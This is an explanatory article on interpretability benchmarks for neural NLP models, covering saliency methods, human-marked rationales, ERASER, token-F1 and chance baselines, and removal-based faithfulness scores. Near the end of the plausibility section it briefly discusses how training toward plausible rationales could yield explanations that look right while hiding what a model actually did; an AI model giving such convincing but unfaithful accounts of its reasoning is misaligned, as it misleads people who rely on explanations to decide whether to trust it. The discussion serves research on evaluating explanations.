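# Fine-grained interpretability benchmarks for neural NLP models

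## What an interpretability benchmark for language models measures

An interpretability benchmark is a dataset with a scoring rule for testing explanations of a neural network. Most benchmarks in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computing that deals with human language) score a model's answers, for example by the share of film reviews it correctly labels as positive or negative. An interpretability benchmark instead scores an account of how the model reached an answer, or of what information the model holds while computing one. Such benchmarks are needed because a neural network computes its output by arithmetic on millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can work out the reason for the output by reading those numbers. Researchers have many procedures for producing explanations, but the results often disagree. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's 2021 survey of these procedures,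 *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, found that the field has no consensus on how to measure the quality of an explanation.

### The models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the vectors it receives. These vectors are the model's internal representations. After a few layers, the vector for the word "is" also contains information from the surrounding words.

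Three types of model recur in this literature. The LSTM (long short-term memory network, 1997) processes tokens one at a time and carries a memory from each to the next. BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) are encoders, which process a whole sentence at once, so each token's vector can draw on words to its left and right. Researchers usually train them further for one task, such as classifying reviews. Today's chatbots run on decoder models, which predict the next token from the tokens before it and generate text by repeating that step. Many of the best-known benchmark scores come from LSTMs and encoders. Those scores are now of historical interest, but the reasoning behind the tests also applies to decoders.

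### Three senses of "fine-grained"

"Interpretability" means different things in different papers. In the sentence "The author near the senators is good", the verb has to agree with "author", but the nearest noun is the plural "senators". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would give "are" a higher probability than "is".

A benchmark can be fine-grained about the input, meaning that it tests whether an explanation identifies the tokens that raised the probability of a prediction. For the prediction "is", a good explanation singles out "author", while marking the whole sentence would not help. *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses the term in this sense. It lists twelve earlier datasets, of which three mark words, four mark snippets and five mark whole sentences.

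A benchmark can also be fine-grained by linguistic property. For example, it can test whether a model gets subject-verb agreement right when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, rather than testing grammar as a whole. *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives separate scores for grammar, semantics, knowledge, reasoning and computation, though its grammar category still covers much more than agreement. The share of the input marked as evidence also differs between categories, at about 30 percent in the English grammar items and about 60 percent in the computation items.

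The remaining sense concerns the parts of the model. The aim is to find which layer, component or direction in the internal representation holds the fact that "author" is singular, and whether a change there would turn "is" into "are". Sajjad, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021) use the term this way in *Fine-grained Interpretation and Causation Analysis in Deep NLP Models*. They criticize earlier work for mostly interpreting full vectors and leaving out the individual neurons, the single numbers that make up a vector.

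Wang and colleagues' benchmark is fine-grained in that it scores single tokens, but coarse in that it tests whole tasks, such as sentiment analysis, and does not locate anything inside the network.

### How saliency methods score tokens

A saliency method gives each input token a score for how much it mattered to the output. Four methods cover most of the ground.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, starts from the gradient: the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly. The plain gradient has a flaw, and a one-variable network is enough to show it. Let the output rise from 0 to 1 as the input x goes from 0 to 1, and stay flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although x produced the entire rise. The remedy is to collect gradients along the whole way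 from a neutral baseline input x′ to the real input x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

F is the output under study, say the probability of "is" after "The author near the senators", and i picks out one number in the input embeddings. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline. The computer moves from the baseline to the real input in small equal steps (20 to 300 were usually enough), averages the gradients at those steps, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. A token's score is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its embedding. In the one-variable network, the gradient is 1 for half the way and 0 for the other half, so the average is ½, the distance is 2, and x gets a score of 1, the full change in output. In general, the scores should add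 up to F(x) − F(x′), so their total can be used to check the calculation.

Attribution scores depend on the choice of baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input gets a score of ½ against the baseline (0, 0), but the scores are 0 and 1 against (1, 0). Both sets of scores are correct for their baselines, even though the model and its prediction are the same.

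Attention weights require almost no extra computation, because the model already computes them. In a transformer (the architecture of BERT, RoBERTa and current decoders), each layer builds a token's new vector partly from a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, and these weights can also serve as importance scores. A researcher still has to decide which of the many sets of weights to use or how to average them. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that the weights are incomplete as an explanation of an LSTM with attention, because a token can also influence the output through the memory. Different weights can also yield nearly the same prediction, according to work that Sarpong and Commey review, which makes it hard to treat any one set as *the* explanation.

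LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the model's internals. A common version for text makes many copies of the input with random tokens masked and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the output from which tokens are present, counting copies close to the original more heavily. Each token's score is its weight in the linear model, which can be negative. A penalty pushes many weights to zero, which keeps the explanation short. The scores depend on how the tokens are masked, and masking can produce unnatural inputs such as "The near senators".

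Erasure, the most direct method, removes part of the input or the model and measures how the output changes. If masking "author" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.9 to 0.6, "author" would score 0.3. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words, dimensions of word vectors and hidden units, and measured the change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some erasures improved the decision, which suggested that the model had relied on input it should not have. Erasing one word at a time fails when two words each suffice for the answer, because removing either changes little and both look unimportant. Li and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision, which avoids this problem.

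A rationale is the set of tokens offered as evidence for an output. To turn scores into a rationale, someone has to decide how many tokens to keep. Wang and colleagues keep the same share of tokens that their human annotators marked on average, which for English sentiment analysis is 20.1 percent, or about four tokens in a review of twenty. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) represents a rationale as a row of ones and zeros, one per token. Rationales from methods and from people then have the same form, so researchers can compare them.

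### Plausibility and faithfulness

Interpretability benchmarks can measure an explanation's plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what people regard as the evidence, and its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what produced the model's output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed separate metrics for the two in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets with human rationales.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for evaluating how faithful an explanation is separately from how convincing it is. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since it can lead the judge to trust the prediction more than is justified. They conclude that a faithfulness test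 should not rely on people's opinions of an explanation, because people who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Nor should the test use correct labels, because an explanation method should also find the causes of wrong predictions.

An explanation can be useful without showing how a model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, but they would learn nothing about how it reaches its answers.

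Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing faithfulness tests rest on three unsafe assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from the opposite premise in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, that identical behaviour can come from radically different mechanisms. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs with similar outputs, so their explanations should match. The third, which erasure tests need, is that each part of the input contributes independently. The phrase "not good" is a counterexample, because "not" changes what "good" contributes.

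Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model and loses information, so there will be some input on which the two disagree. If one such input is enough to fail a method, every method fails, and the test can't help anyone choose between them. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. This seems right, and it is why benchmarks report scores instead of pass-or-fail verdicts. But they leave open how to define the degrees, and much of the later work tries to define them.

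### A right answer through a shortcut

The difference between the two properties is easiest to see in a model that is right for a bad reason. A standard example is classifying online newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism. In O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, a random forest, which combines many decision trees (here 500), does this with 92.4 percent accuracy on test data. That accuracy is suspiciously high for two groups that share so much vocabulary. One of LIME's developers noted in an interview with the podcast Data Skeptic that the posts still contain their email headers, which have nothing to do with religion. Boyd-Graber's lecture slides, *Interpretability*, show that some of the give-away words appear in 21 percent of the training examples, almost always under atheism, and another appears in 11 percent, always under atheism.

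Suppose the classifier correctly labels an atheist's post because of its header. One explanation highlights "God" and "evidence" in the body, and another highlights the header. The second looks absurd but is faithful. Most readers would prefer the first, and a benchmark of human rationales would score it higher, even though it is false. Anyone who judged explanations by plausibility alone would pick the wrong one and miss that the classifier will fail on posts without headers.

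Neural networks do the same. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that the name "charles" had become a trigger for "yes/no". Lee and colleagues cite a larger case in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Popular datasets let models predict the answer from only one of the two sentences. A rationale with sensible words from both sentences would look convincing to a reader but misdescribe a model that used only one.

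So if there is independent evidence that an explanation is faithful, its low plausibility is a finding about the model rather than a defect in the explanation.

### Every score belongs to a model and a method

A benchmark always scores a model and a saliency method together, because the method produces the explanation of the model's behaviour. Which model appears more interpretable can therefore depend on the method, as Wang and colleagues' 2022 results on English sentiment analysis show. One of their measures checks how similarly a method ranks the tokens of a text before and after a small edit, with higher scores meaning more consistent rankings. With integrated gradients, RoBERTa-base scored 64.1 and the larger RoBERTa-large scored 40.6. With attention weights, RoBERTa-large scored higher, at 75.9 against 69.2. These models are no longer current, but the problem is not specific to RoBERTa.

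A low plausibility score might mean that the model uses the wrong evidence, or that it uses the right evidence and the method misreports it. The two errors can also cancel, so the newsgroup classifier would score well with a method that favours topical words. Sundararajan and colleagues encountered this problem early and could find no empirical test that separated errors in the model from errors in the method, or either from the side effects of feeding the network altered inputs. They turned instead to axioms, such as the requirement that two networks with identical outputs on every input get identical attribution scores.

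Axioms have not settled the matter. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, ran six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey argue that such disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods use the same baseline and other settings. Comparing several methods on one model is safer than comparing several models with one method, because a method may suit one architecture better than another.

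The benchmarks also differ in the evidence they use, and each kind of evidence answers its own question.

| Evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Words that people marked | Does the explanation pick out what people regard as the evidence? |
| Changed inputs | Does the output change when the supposedly important tokens go, and does the explanation hold steady under harmless rewording? |
| Answers known by construction | Does the method find the evidence that researchers planted? |
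| Minimal pairs (two sentences that differ only in the property under test) | Does the model give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The author near the senators"? |
| Probes (small classifiers trained on internal representations) | Can a classifier read off from the model's vectors that "author" is singular? |
| Interventions (replacing part of the internal state during a run) | Does changing that part turn "is" into "are", and which set of components, or circuit, carries out the task? |

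## Comparing explanations with the words people marked

The simplest way to score a rationale is to count how many of its tokens a person also marked, which measures its plausibility. The count is only as reliable as the marks, so collecting them is much of the work of building such a benchmark.

### ERASER's seven datasets

ERASER, whose final version appeared in 2020, put seven existing English datasets into one format. Each item has an input, a correct label and the evidence people marked for that label.

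| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens | Unit of marking | Agreement between people (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Say whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | snippet | no figure |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | snippet | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Label a review positive or negative | 774 | snippet | 0.71 |
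| FEVER | Say whether a source text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | sentence | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Judge an answer that depends on several sentences | 303 | sentence | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice question using common sense | 28 | snippet | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | word | 0.74 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. DeYoung and colleagues call these levels of agreement substantial or better. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, however, they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator, which raises kappa.

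Only e-SNLI has marks on single words. Coarser marks are a problem when testing saliency methods because a precise method can get a low score. Suppose people marked a whole sentence of 20 tokens, and a method picks only the three that determine the answer. All three picks are correct, but they cover only 15 percent of the marked tokens.

Marks can also be incomplete. The first annotators of Movie Reviews did not have to mark all the evidence, so a method could lose points for choosing valid evidence that nobody had marked. DeYoung and colleagues collected more complete marks for some or all of the test items in Movie Reviews, BoolQ and Evidence Inference.

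### Marking single tokens

Wang and colleagues set out to mark evidence token by token in both English and Chinese. They chose three tasks: sentiment analysis, sentence similarity (deciding whether two questions mean the same thing) and reading comprehension (finding the answer to a question in a passage). The English sentiment items are 1,500 film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and 400 longer film reviews. The English question pairs come from the website Quora. The English reading comprehension items come from the dataset SQuAD 2.0 and include 500 questions that their passages do not answer. The Chinese sentiment items come from the logs of a public sentiment-analysis service, and the other Chinese items come from existing datasets. Each task has about 2,000 items per language, and each item pairs an original text with an altered version to test whether rationales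 stay consistent.

The annotators had to produce rationales with three properties:

- **Sufficiency:** people can make the correct prediction from the marked tokens alone.
- **Compactness:** every marked token is needed, so that removing any one changes the prediction or makes it harder.
- **Comprehensiveness:** the tokens left over do not give the answer away.

These are people's judgements of the words that people marked. Faithfulness tests use scores with the same names, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but those scores measure changes in a model's output.

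Compactness and comprehensiveness can conflict. One positive review in the benchmark admits that the film is clichéd and continues: "this crowd-pleaser's fresh dialogue, energetic music, and good-natured spunk are often infectious". If an annotator marks only "fresh dialogue", the remaining praise still shows that the review is positive, so the rationale is not comprehensive. If the annotator marks all the praise as one rationale, it is not compact, because it would still be sufficient without "energetic music". No single set of tokens can have both properties when separate parts of a text are each enough to support the same answer.

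Wang and colleagues therefore let an input have several rationale sets. Each set must be sufficient and compact by itself, and together the sets must be comprehensive. They find three sets in this review. On average, English sentiment inputs have 2.1 sets, Chinese sentiment inputs have 1.4, and inputs for the other two tasks have 1.0.

Two language students worked on each task. They marked every token they considered critical and sorted the tokens into sets. Three experienced annotators then scored the resulting rationale from 1 to 3 for sufficiency and comprehensiveness and from 1 to 4 for compactness. To pass, a rationale needed average scores of at least 3.0 for sufficiency, 3.6 for compactness and 2.6 for comprehensiveness. All three annotators therefore had to be certain that the rationale was sufficient, but one could be unsure about each of the other properties. The students corrected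 the rationales that failed, and the annotators scored them again. After three rounds, Wang and colleagues discarded any that still failed.

They also checked the marks by running models on the marked tokens alone. On English sentiment, RoBERTa-base was right 92.4 percent of the time, against 93.8 percent on the full text. In reading comprehension, it did better on the marked tokens alone than on the full text. But with the marked tokens removed, it still labelled 70.6 percent of the sentiment items correctly, where guessing between two labels would give about half. Words that the annotators had judged uninformative apparently still contained evidence the model could use.

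### Token-F1 and IOU-F1

Let $S^p$ be the tokens that a saliency method picks for an input and $S^g$ the tokens that people marked. Precision P is the share of picked tokens that people marked, and recall R is the share of marked tokens that the method picked. F1 combines them:

$$P=\frac{|S^p\cap S^g|}{|S^p|},\qquad R=\frac{|S^p\cap S^g|}{|S^g|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\,|S^p\cap S^g|}{|S^p|+|S^g|}$$

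Token-F1 is the average of this value over all inputs. If an input has several rationale sets, Wang and colleagues use the set that gives the highest F1.

IOU-F1 starts from intersection over union, the number of shared tokens divided by the number of tokens in either set:

$$\mathrm{IOU}=\frac{|S^p\cap S^g|}{|S^p\cup S^g|}$$

IOU-F1 is the fraction of inputs whose IOU is at least 0.5.

Suppose a method picks four tokens, people marked three, and two are in both sets. Precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 4/7, or 0.57. The two sets contain five different tokens, so the IOU is 2/5, or 0.4. That is too low to count as a match, so the input adds nothing to IOU-F1, just as if all four tokens had been wrong.

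The formulas for IOU and token-F1 imply that IOU = F1/(2 − F1), so an IOU of 0.5 corresponds to a token-F1 of two thirds. For inputs with one rationale set, IOU-F1 is therefore the percentage of inputs on which token-F1 reaches two thirds. On English sentiment no method scored above 14.3 percent, which is why Wang and colleagues consider the measure too coarse for single tokens. ERASER's measure of the same name matches individual spans and then computes an F1 from the matches, so scores from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

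### What the saliency methods scored

Wang and colleagues tested integrated gradients, attention weights and LIME on an LSTM and two sizes of RoBERTa. They did not run LIME on reading comprehension because LIME is built for classification. The table gives the lowest and highest token-F1 across the three models, in percent.

| | Sentiment, English | Similarity, English | Reading, English | Sentiment, Chinese | Similarity, Chinese | Reading, Chinese |
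|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 35.0–37.4 | 52.7–54.1 | 18.0–42.1 | 35.2–38.2 | 68.2–71.9 | 19.9–34.0 |
| Attention weights | 23.3–36.6 | 49.6–66.5 | 19.9–26.6 | 24.0–30.7 | 67.2–72.7 | 2.7–28.5 |
| LIME | 36.6–41.5 | 54.5–61.2 | – | 37.3–39.0 | 74.8–77.3 | – |
| Share of the input that people marked | 20.1 | 50.4 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 66.6 | 9.8 |

These are 2022 results for models that are no longer current. On sentiment, LIME agreed best with people, and integrated gradients usually did better than attention. All three methods seem to come closest to human judgement on sentence similarity.

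Much of that apparent success is chance. Suppose an input has n tokens, people marked a share r of them, and a method picks rn tokens at random. Each pick has a probability r of being a marked token, so the expected overlap is r · rn, and

$$E[F_1]=\frac{2\cdot r\cdot rn}{rn+rn}=r$$

A random rationale of the right length thus scores about as much as the share of the input that people marked, which is 50 percent for English similarity and 67 percent for Chinese. The score is slightly lower when the human rationales vary in length and the method always uses the average. Wang and colleagues report no random baseline. On English similarity, integrated gradients scores only two to four points above chance, and attention on the LSTM, at 49.6, is no better than chance. In Chinese, attention on RoBERTa-base is also at chance level, with 67.2.

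Correcting for chance changes the comparison between tasks. When the two rationales have the same length, Cohen's kappa is (F1 − r)/(1 − r), where r is the share of the text marked. The best F1 scores for English similarity, Chinese similarity and English reading comprehension are 66.5, 77.3 and 42.1, which correspond to kappas of roughly 0.32, 0.32 and 0.35. These are estimates from averages, but they suggest that the large gaps between the raw scores mostly reflect how much text people marked.

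DeYoung and colleagues included random token scores in their comparison. They measured agreement by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall as more of the top-ranked tokens count as the rationale. On CoS-E, random scores reached 0.594. Attention was only slightly higher at 0.606, and gradients (0.585) and LIME (0.544) did worse than random. On the long articles of Evidence Inference, attention did much better than random, with 0.506 against 0.014.

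Sentiment is harder to correct because an input can have several sets, while the method always keeps the same share of tokens. In a 20-token review with two separate rationale sets of two tokens each, the method keeps about four tokens. Even if those are the four tokens people marked, the benchmark compares them with one set at a time, so precision is 2/4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. The fixed length therefore caps the score when sets are short. If the only set is a single word, the highest possible F1 is 0.4.

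Because the benchmark uses whichever set fits better, it also raises the scores of random explanations. Four random tokens in this review score 0.23 on average, so a score of 0.40 belongs on a scale from 0.23 to 0.67 rather than from 0 to 1. With two sets of four tokens each, the random average would be 0.31 and the highest possible score 1. The published ratio of 20.1 percent could refer to one set or to all sets together, so the true scale is uncertain. To interpret a score, readers would need a random baseline and the best achievable score for each input.

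### Evidence for a missing word

The same research group built a companion benchmark for language models that have had no training for a particular task. In *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models*, the model fills in a masked word, and people have marked the context tokens that support the correct word. There are 3,060 English items and 2,911 Chinese ones, in five categories:

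- **Grammar:** after "international fleet of 285", the missing noun has to be plural. Other items test verb agreement, tense, pronoun case and comparatives.
- **Semantics:** the city of Austin has a total *area* of so many square kilometres.
- **Knowledge:** the country directly to the east of Belgium is *Germany*.
- **Reasoning:** broken glass stabbed a man's eyes, and then he went *blind*.
- **Computation:** a 4-foot tree that grows 5 feet a year takes *5* years to reach 29 feet.

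A masked word qualified only if all three annotators judged it the only possible answer or one of the top three. The rationales went through the same loop of marking, rating and correction, but without the comprehensiveness requirement, which according to the paper is unsuitable for this kind of prediction.

The English results cover two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa. All figures are percentages, and ranges run from the lowest to the highest result among the four models.

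| Category | Items | Correct word ranked first | Share of input marked | Token-F1, attention | Token-F1, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 1,365 | 52.2–72.0 | 29.8 | 47–55 | 34–39 |
| Semantics | 793 | 62.7–73.6 | 31.6 | 40–44 | 37–42 |
| Knowledge | 295 | 0.7–5.1 | 45.8 | 55–59 | 56–66 |
| Reasoning | 300 | 24.0–40.5 | 48.5 | 53–63 | 54–57 |
| Computation | 307 | 0.5–2.0 | 59.7 | 57–62 | 62–66 |

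The accuracies describe encoders from 2018 and 2019, but the plausibility scores are still instructive. The models' explanations agree with people best on computation, even though the models could hardly do arithmetic. Chance explains this, since a random rationale would score about 60 percent on computation and attention is within three points of that. On grammar, a random rationale would score about 30 percent, and attention is 17 to 25 points above it. The paper reports that plausibility rises with the length of the rationale, which would also happen if the words were picked at random.

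This result is more encouraging for linguists than the raw scores suggest, because grammar is the category in which these models' attention weights most clearly picked out the words that people consider relevant. However, the category mixes many phenomena, so we can't tell from the score whether the models attended to the subject when they chose a verb.

The knowledge and computation items have a further problem, because people marked the evidence for the correct word and the models almost never gave that word. If the correct word is "Germany" and a model answers "France", an accurate explanation of its answer need not match the marked evidence. *UNIREX* (2021) raises the same objection for classifiers, where human rationales support the correct label even when the model predicted another. It adds a user study in which people saw a film-review sentence with a rationale and guessed which label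 the model had chosen. This test still relies on human readers, but it concerns the model's own prediction.

### Current decoder models

A researcher can ask a decoder model for the words that support an answer and compare this self-explanation with human marks without using a saliency method. Brandl and Eberle (2024) did this in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, whose later version covers Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They used Cohen's kappa instead of F1 because F1 ignores chance agreement and depends on how much text is marked. For film reviews and news articles, they requested a rationale only after a correct answer, so that the predicted label matched the correct one.

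On short English film-review sentences, agreement between the explanations and the words people marked was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On news articles about forced labour, which averaged 945 tokens, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48. Agreement was higher for signs such as excessive overtime, which have telling keywords ("hours", "day"), than for the abuse of vulnerable people, which articles tend to describe indirectly. On claims about climate change, agreement was only 0.12 to 0.24. But the three people who marked those claims agreed with one another at only 0.36, so an explanation that matched one annotator exactly would not have scored much higher.

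Brandl and Eberle also ran saliency methods on these models. The highest-scoring tokens were often structural, such as the start-of-text marker, which no person would mark as evidence. They attribute this to the role such tokens play in the model's internal processing. A saliency method applied to a decoder can therefore get a low plausibility score for reasons that have little to do with the content of the text.

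Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) show the human ceiling more clearly in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* Two people independently marked the evidence for each of 186 Czech and Slovak claims, and the average F1 between them was 48. Against one of the two sets of marks, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 55, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 56, and random spans scored below 18. Both models' selections matched an annotator's marks more closely than the annotators' marks matched each other, and much larger models did no better.

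These scores do not show that the models are better than people at finding evidence. They cover only valid answers, and many models failed to copy the text word for word. One produced invalid output for 61.8 percent of the items. All the models also matched one of the two sets of marks better, and the annotators had used different software for each set. Once a model reaches the level of human agreement, a higher score may just mean that its choices match one annotator's habits.

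The length of the highlighted text also affects these models' scores. In *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), models had to highlight the relevant passages of a document. Llama-3.1-8B highlighted more than half the document in about 81 percent of cases in one collection and 70 percent in another. Its recall was high because longer highlights capture more of the relevant text, and highlighting everything gives a recall of 1. GPT-4.1-mini had higher precision and F1.

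In *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs* (2026), a small model highlights parts of a text for a second model that answers questions about it. It learned to do this without evidence labels, but its highlights matched the human marks in the question-answering dataset HotpotQA with an F1 of 0.68 at 0.6 billion parameters and 0.78 at 8 billion. In this dataset, the parts people marked seem to coincide with the parts that help another model answer.

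Token scores also don't show how the words combine. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on BERT and BART (a 2019 model that pairs an encoder with a decoder), tested explanations that link a word or phrase in one sentence to its counterpart in the other. These explanations picked out the right tokens more often than they linked them the way people did. For example, a method can pick out "sits" and "lying" without linking them as the words that contradict each other.

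Some recent benchmarks, including *Learning to Explain* (2026) and *LIME-LLM* (2026), don't start from words people marked. Both papers use reference rationales that a language model wrote and two people then verified, for 195 film-review sentences and 51 sentences testing grammatical acceptability. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance as kappa does, was 0.84 on the reviews and 0.64 on the grammar sentences. Having a model write the rationales saves a great deal of labour, but people may accept a proposed rationale that they would not have chosen themselves. Another language model may then score well because it resembles the one that wrote the references.

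### What the marks are evidence of

All these scores treat human marks as the right answer. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested that assumption in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, which examines six datasets, four of them from ERASER. The share of text marked ranged from 11 percent in Movie Reviews to 35 percent in SST, where a heuristic derived the marks from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases. The share could also depend on the label. In a set of comments by Wikipedia editors, people marked about 35 percent of the words in personal attacks and under 5 percent in harmless comments, because they were told to highlight attacks. The evidence that a comment is harmless is the absence of an attack, which people can't highlight.

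Some marks were incomplete. In one FEVER item, the annotator did not mark the title of the album the claim was about, and in an abusive comment, the annotator missed the second insult. DeYoung and colleagues treat FEVER's evidence as more or less complete, while Carton and colleagues do not expect it to be.

Carton and colleagues then removed random tokens from the human rationales and measured how RoBERTa's predictions changed. In the three tasks that classify a single text, the rationales were redundant, so many marked words could be removed without much effect. In the tasks that compare a text with a claim or question, the marked words depended more on one another. Human rationales also did not reliably score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the models. Yet in four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate on the human rationales alone than on the full text, under at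 least one of two training schemes. The rationales contain useful evidence for the task, but Carton and colleagues conclude that human rationales "may not be simply treated as gold standard".

Better annotation would fix the omissions, but not the more basic problem that people mark what would convince them, which may not be what the model used. The instructions sometimes ask people to mark what convinces them. Jarolím and colleagues, for example, told their annotators to "Highlight the part that most convinces you that the given statement is true". Wang and colleagues had annotators rely on their intuitions about how a model decides, but the annotators had no model to examine.

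*Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) illustrates the difference with a grammatical example. In "A report about the Impressionists has won the writing competition", most people would mark "report" as the reason for "has". A model might instead rely on "A", because it guarantees a singular noun and may appear with "has" more often than "report" does in the training data. A faithful explanation would then highlight "A" and score zero against the human marks, even though "A" is a valid cue for the correct verb.

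The reverse error occurs in medical coding. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) compared rationales for the diagnosis codes that a model assigns to patient records. Rationales generated by large language models agreed best with human marks, followed by a naive baseline that just marked the medical terms linked to a code. Rationales from the coding model itself scored very low. Agreement with human marks therefore ranked rationales that never drew on the coding model's workings above those that did, which is the wrong order for explanations of that model.

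Defenders of plausibility can reply that explanations are for people, who have little use for one they can't follow. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) grants that explanation has a social and communicative role and that writing a good rationale is an achievement in its own right. It denies only that a plausible rationale identifies the source of a decision. The defenders' reply seems right for fact-checking. Jarolím and colleagues cite evidence that readers judge a short, well-chosen passage faster than a long one and just as accurately. A reader can see when the passage supports the claim, so it hardly matters how the model found it.

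The reply is weaker when readers can't check the answer themselves and so use the explanation to decide whether to trust the model, like the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which people often found a language model's self-explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) repeats Jacovi and Goldberg's related concern that making plausibility a criterion of good explanations might encourage deception. Training a model to match human rationales could produce explanations that look right whatever the model is doing, and comparing them with human marks would not reveal the problem.

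## Changing the input to test faithfulness

An explanation can match the words people marked even if the model didn't use those words. To test whether it did, researchers change the input and measure the effect on the model's output or on the explanation. In removal tests, they take words out and measure how far the predicted probability falls. In rewording tests, they change the phrasing but keep the meaning, and check whether the explanation stays the same.

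### Removing words

Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted label $j$ on the input $x$. Let $r$ be the rationale, and $x\setminus r$ the input without it. In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues define two scores:

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j,\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$$

A low sufficiency score means the rationale alone nearly preserves the prediction, while a high comprehensiveness score means removing the rationale weakens the prediction.

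Suppose a classifier gives the review "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb and moving" a 0.90 probability of being positive. One explanation method selects "superb" and "moving". The probability is 0.85 with only these two words and 0.40 with only the rest of the review. Sufficiency is therefore 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 (lower is better) and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 (higher is better), so both scores are good. Another method selects only "superb". The probability is 0.80 with that word alone and 0.82 without it, because "moving" remains. Sufficiency is still good at 0.10, but comprehensiveness is only 0.08. The two scores can disagree in this way when a text contains redundant evidence.

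Either score can be negative. A negative sufficiency score means that the model is more confident on the rationale than on the full text, perhaps because the rationale leaves out the words about the thin plot. Both scores also depend on length. A rationale that contains the whole text gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0, and removing it leaves no text at all, so a fair comparison has to give every method the same number of tokens. ERASER sets this number to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset.

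A saliency method produces a ranking, though, and any single cut-off ignores most of it. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens and record the probability each time. These values form a perturbation curve, which falls early if the ranking is good. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages the gaps between the curve and the original probability:

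$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal B|}\big(m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r_k)_j\big)$$

Here $|\mathcal B|$ is the number of cut-offs, which is five, and $r_k$ contains the tokens removed at step $k$. Step 0 removes nothing and adds zero. If the probability starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.88, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, the drops from 0.90 add up to 1.17, and the AOPC is 1.17/6, or about 0.20. If another ranking places the important tokens later and the probabilities are 0.90, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.40, the AOPC is about 0.10. For sufficiency, the calculation keeps the top tokens at each step instead of removing them. The cut-offs suit long documents better than short ones because 5 percent of a short input can be less than one token, as it is for the average e-SNLI input of 16 tokens.

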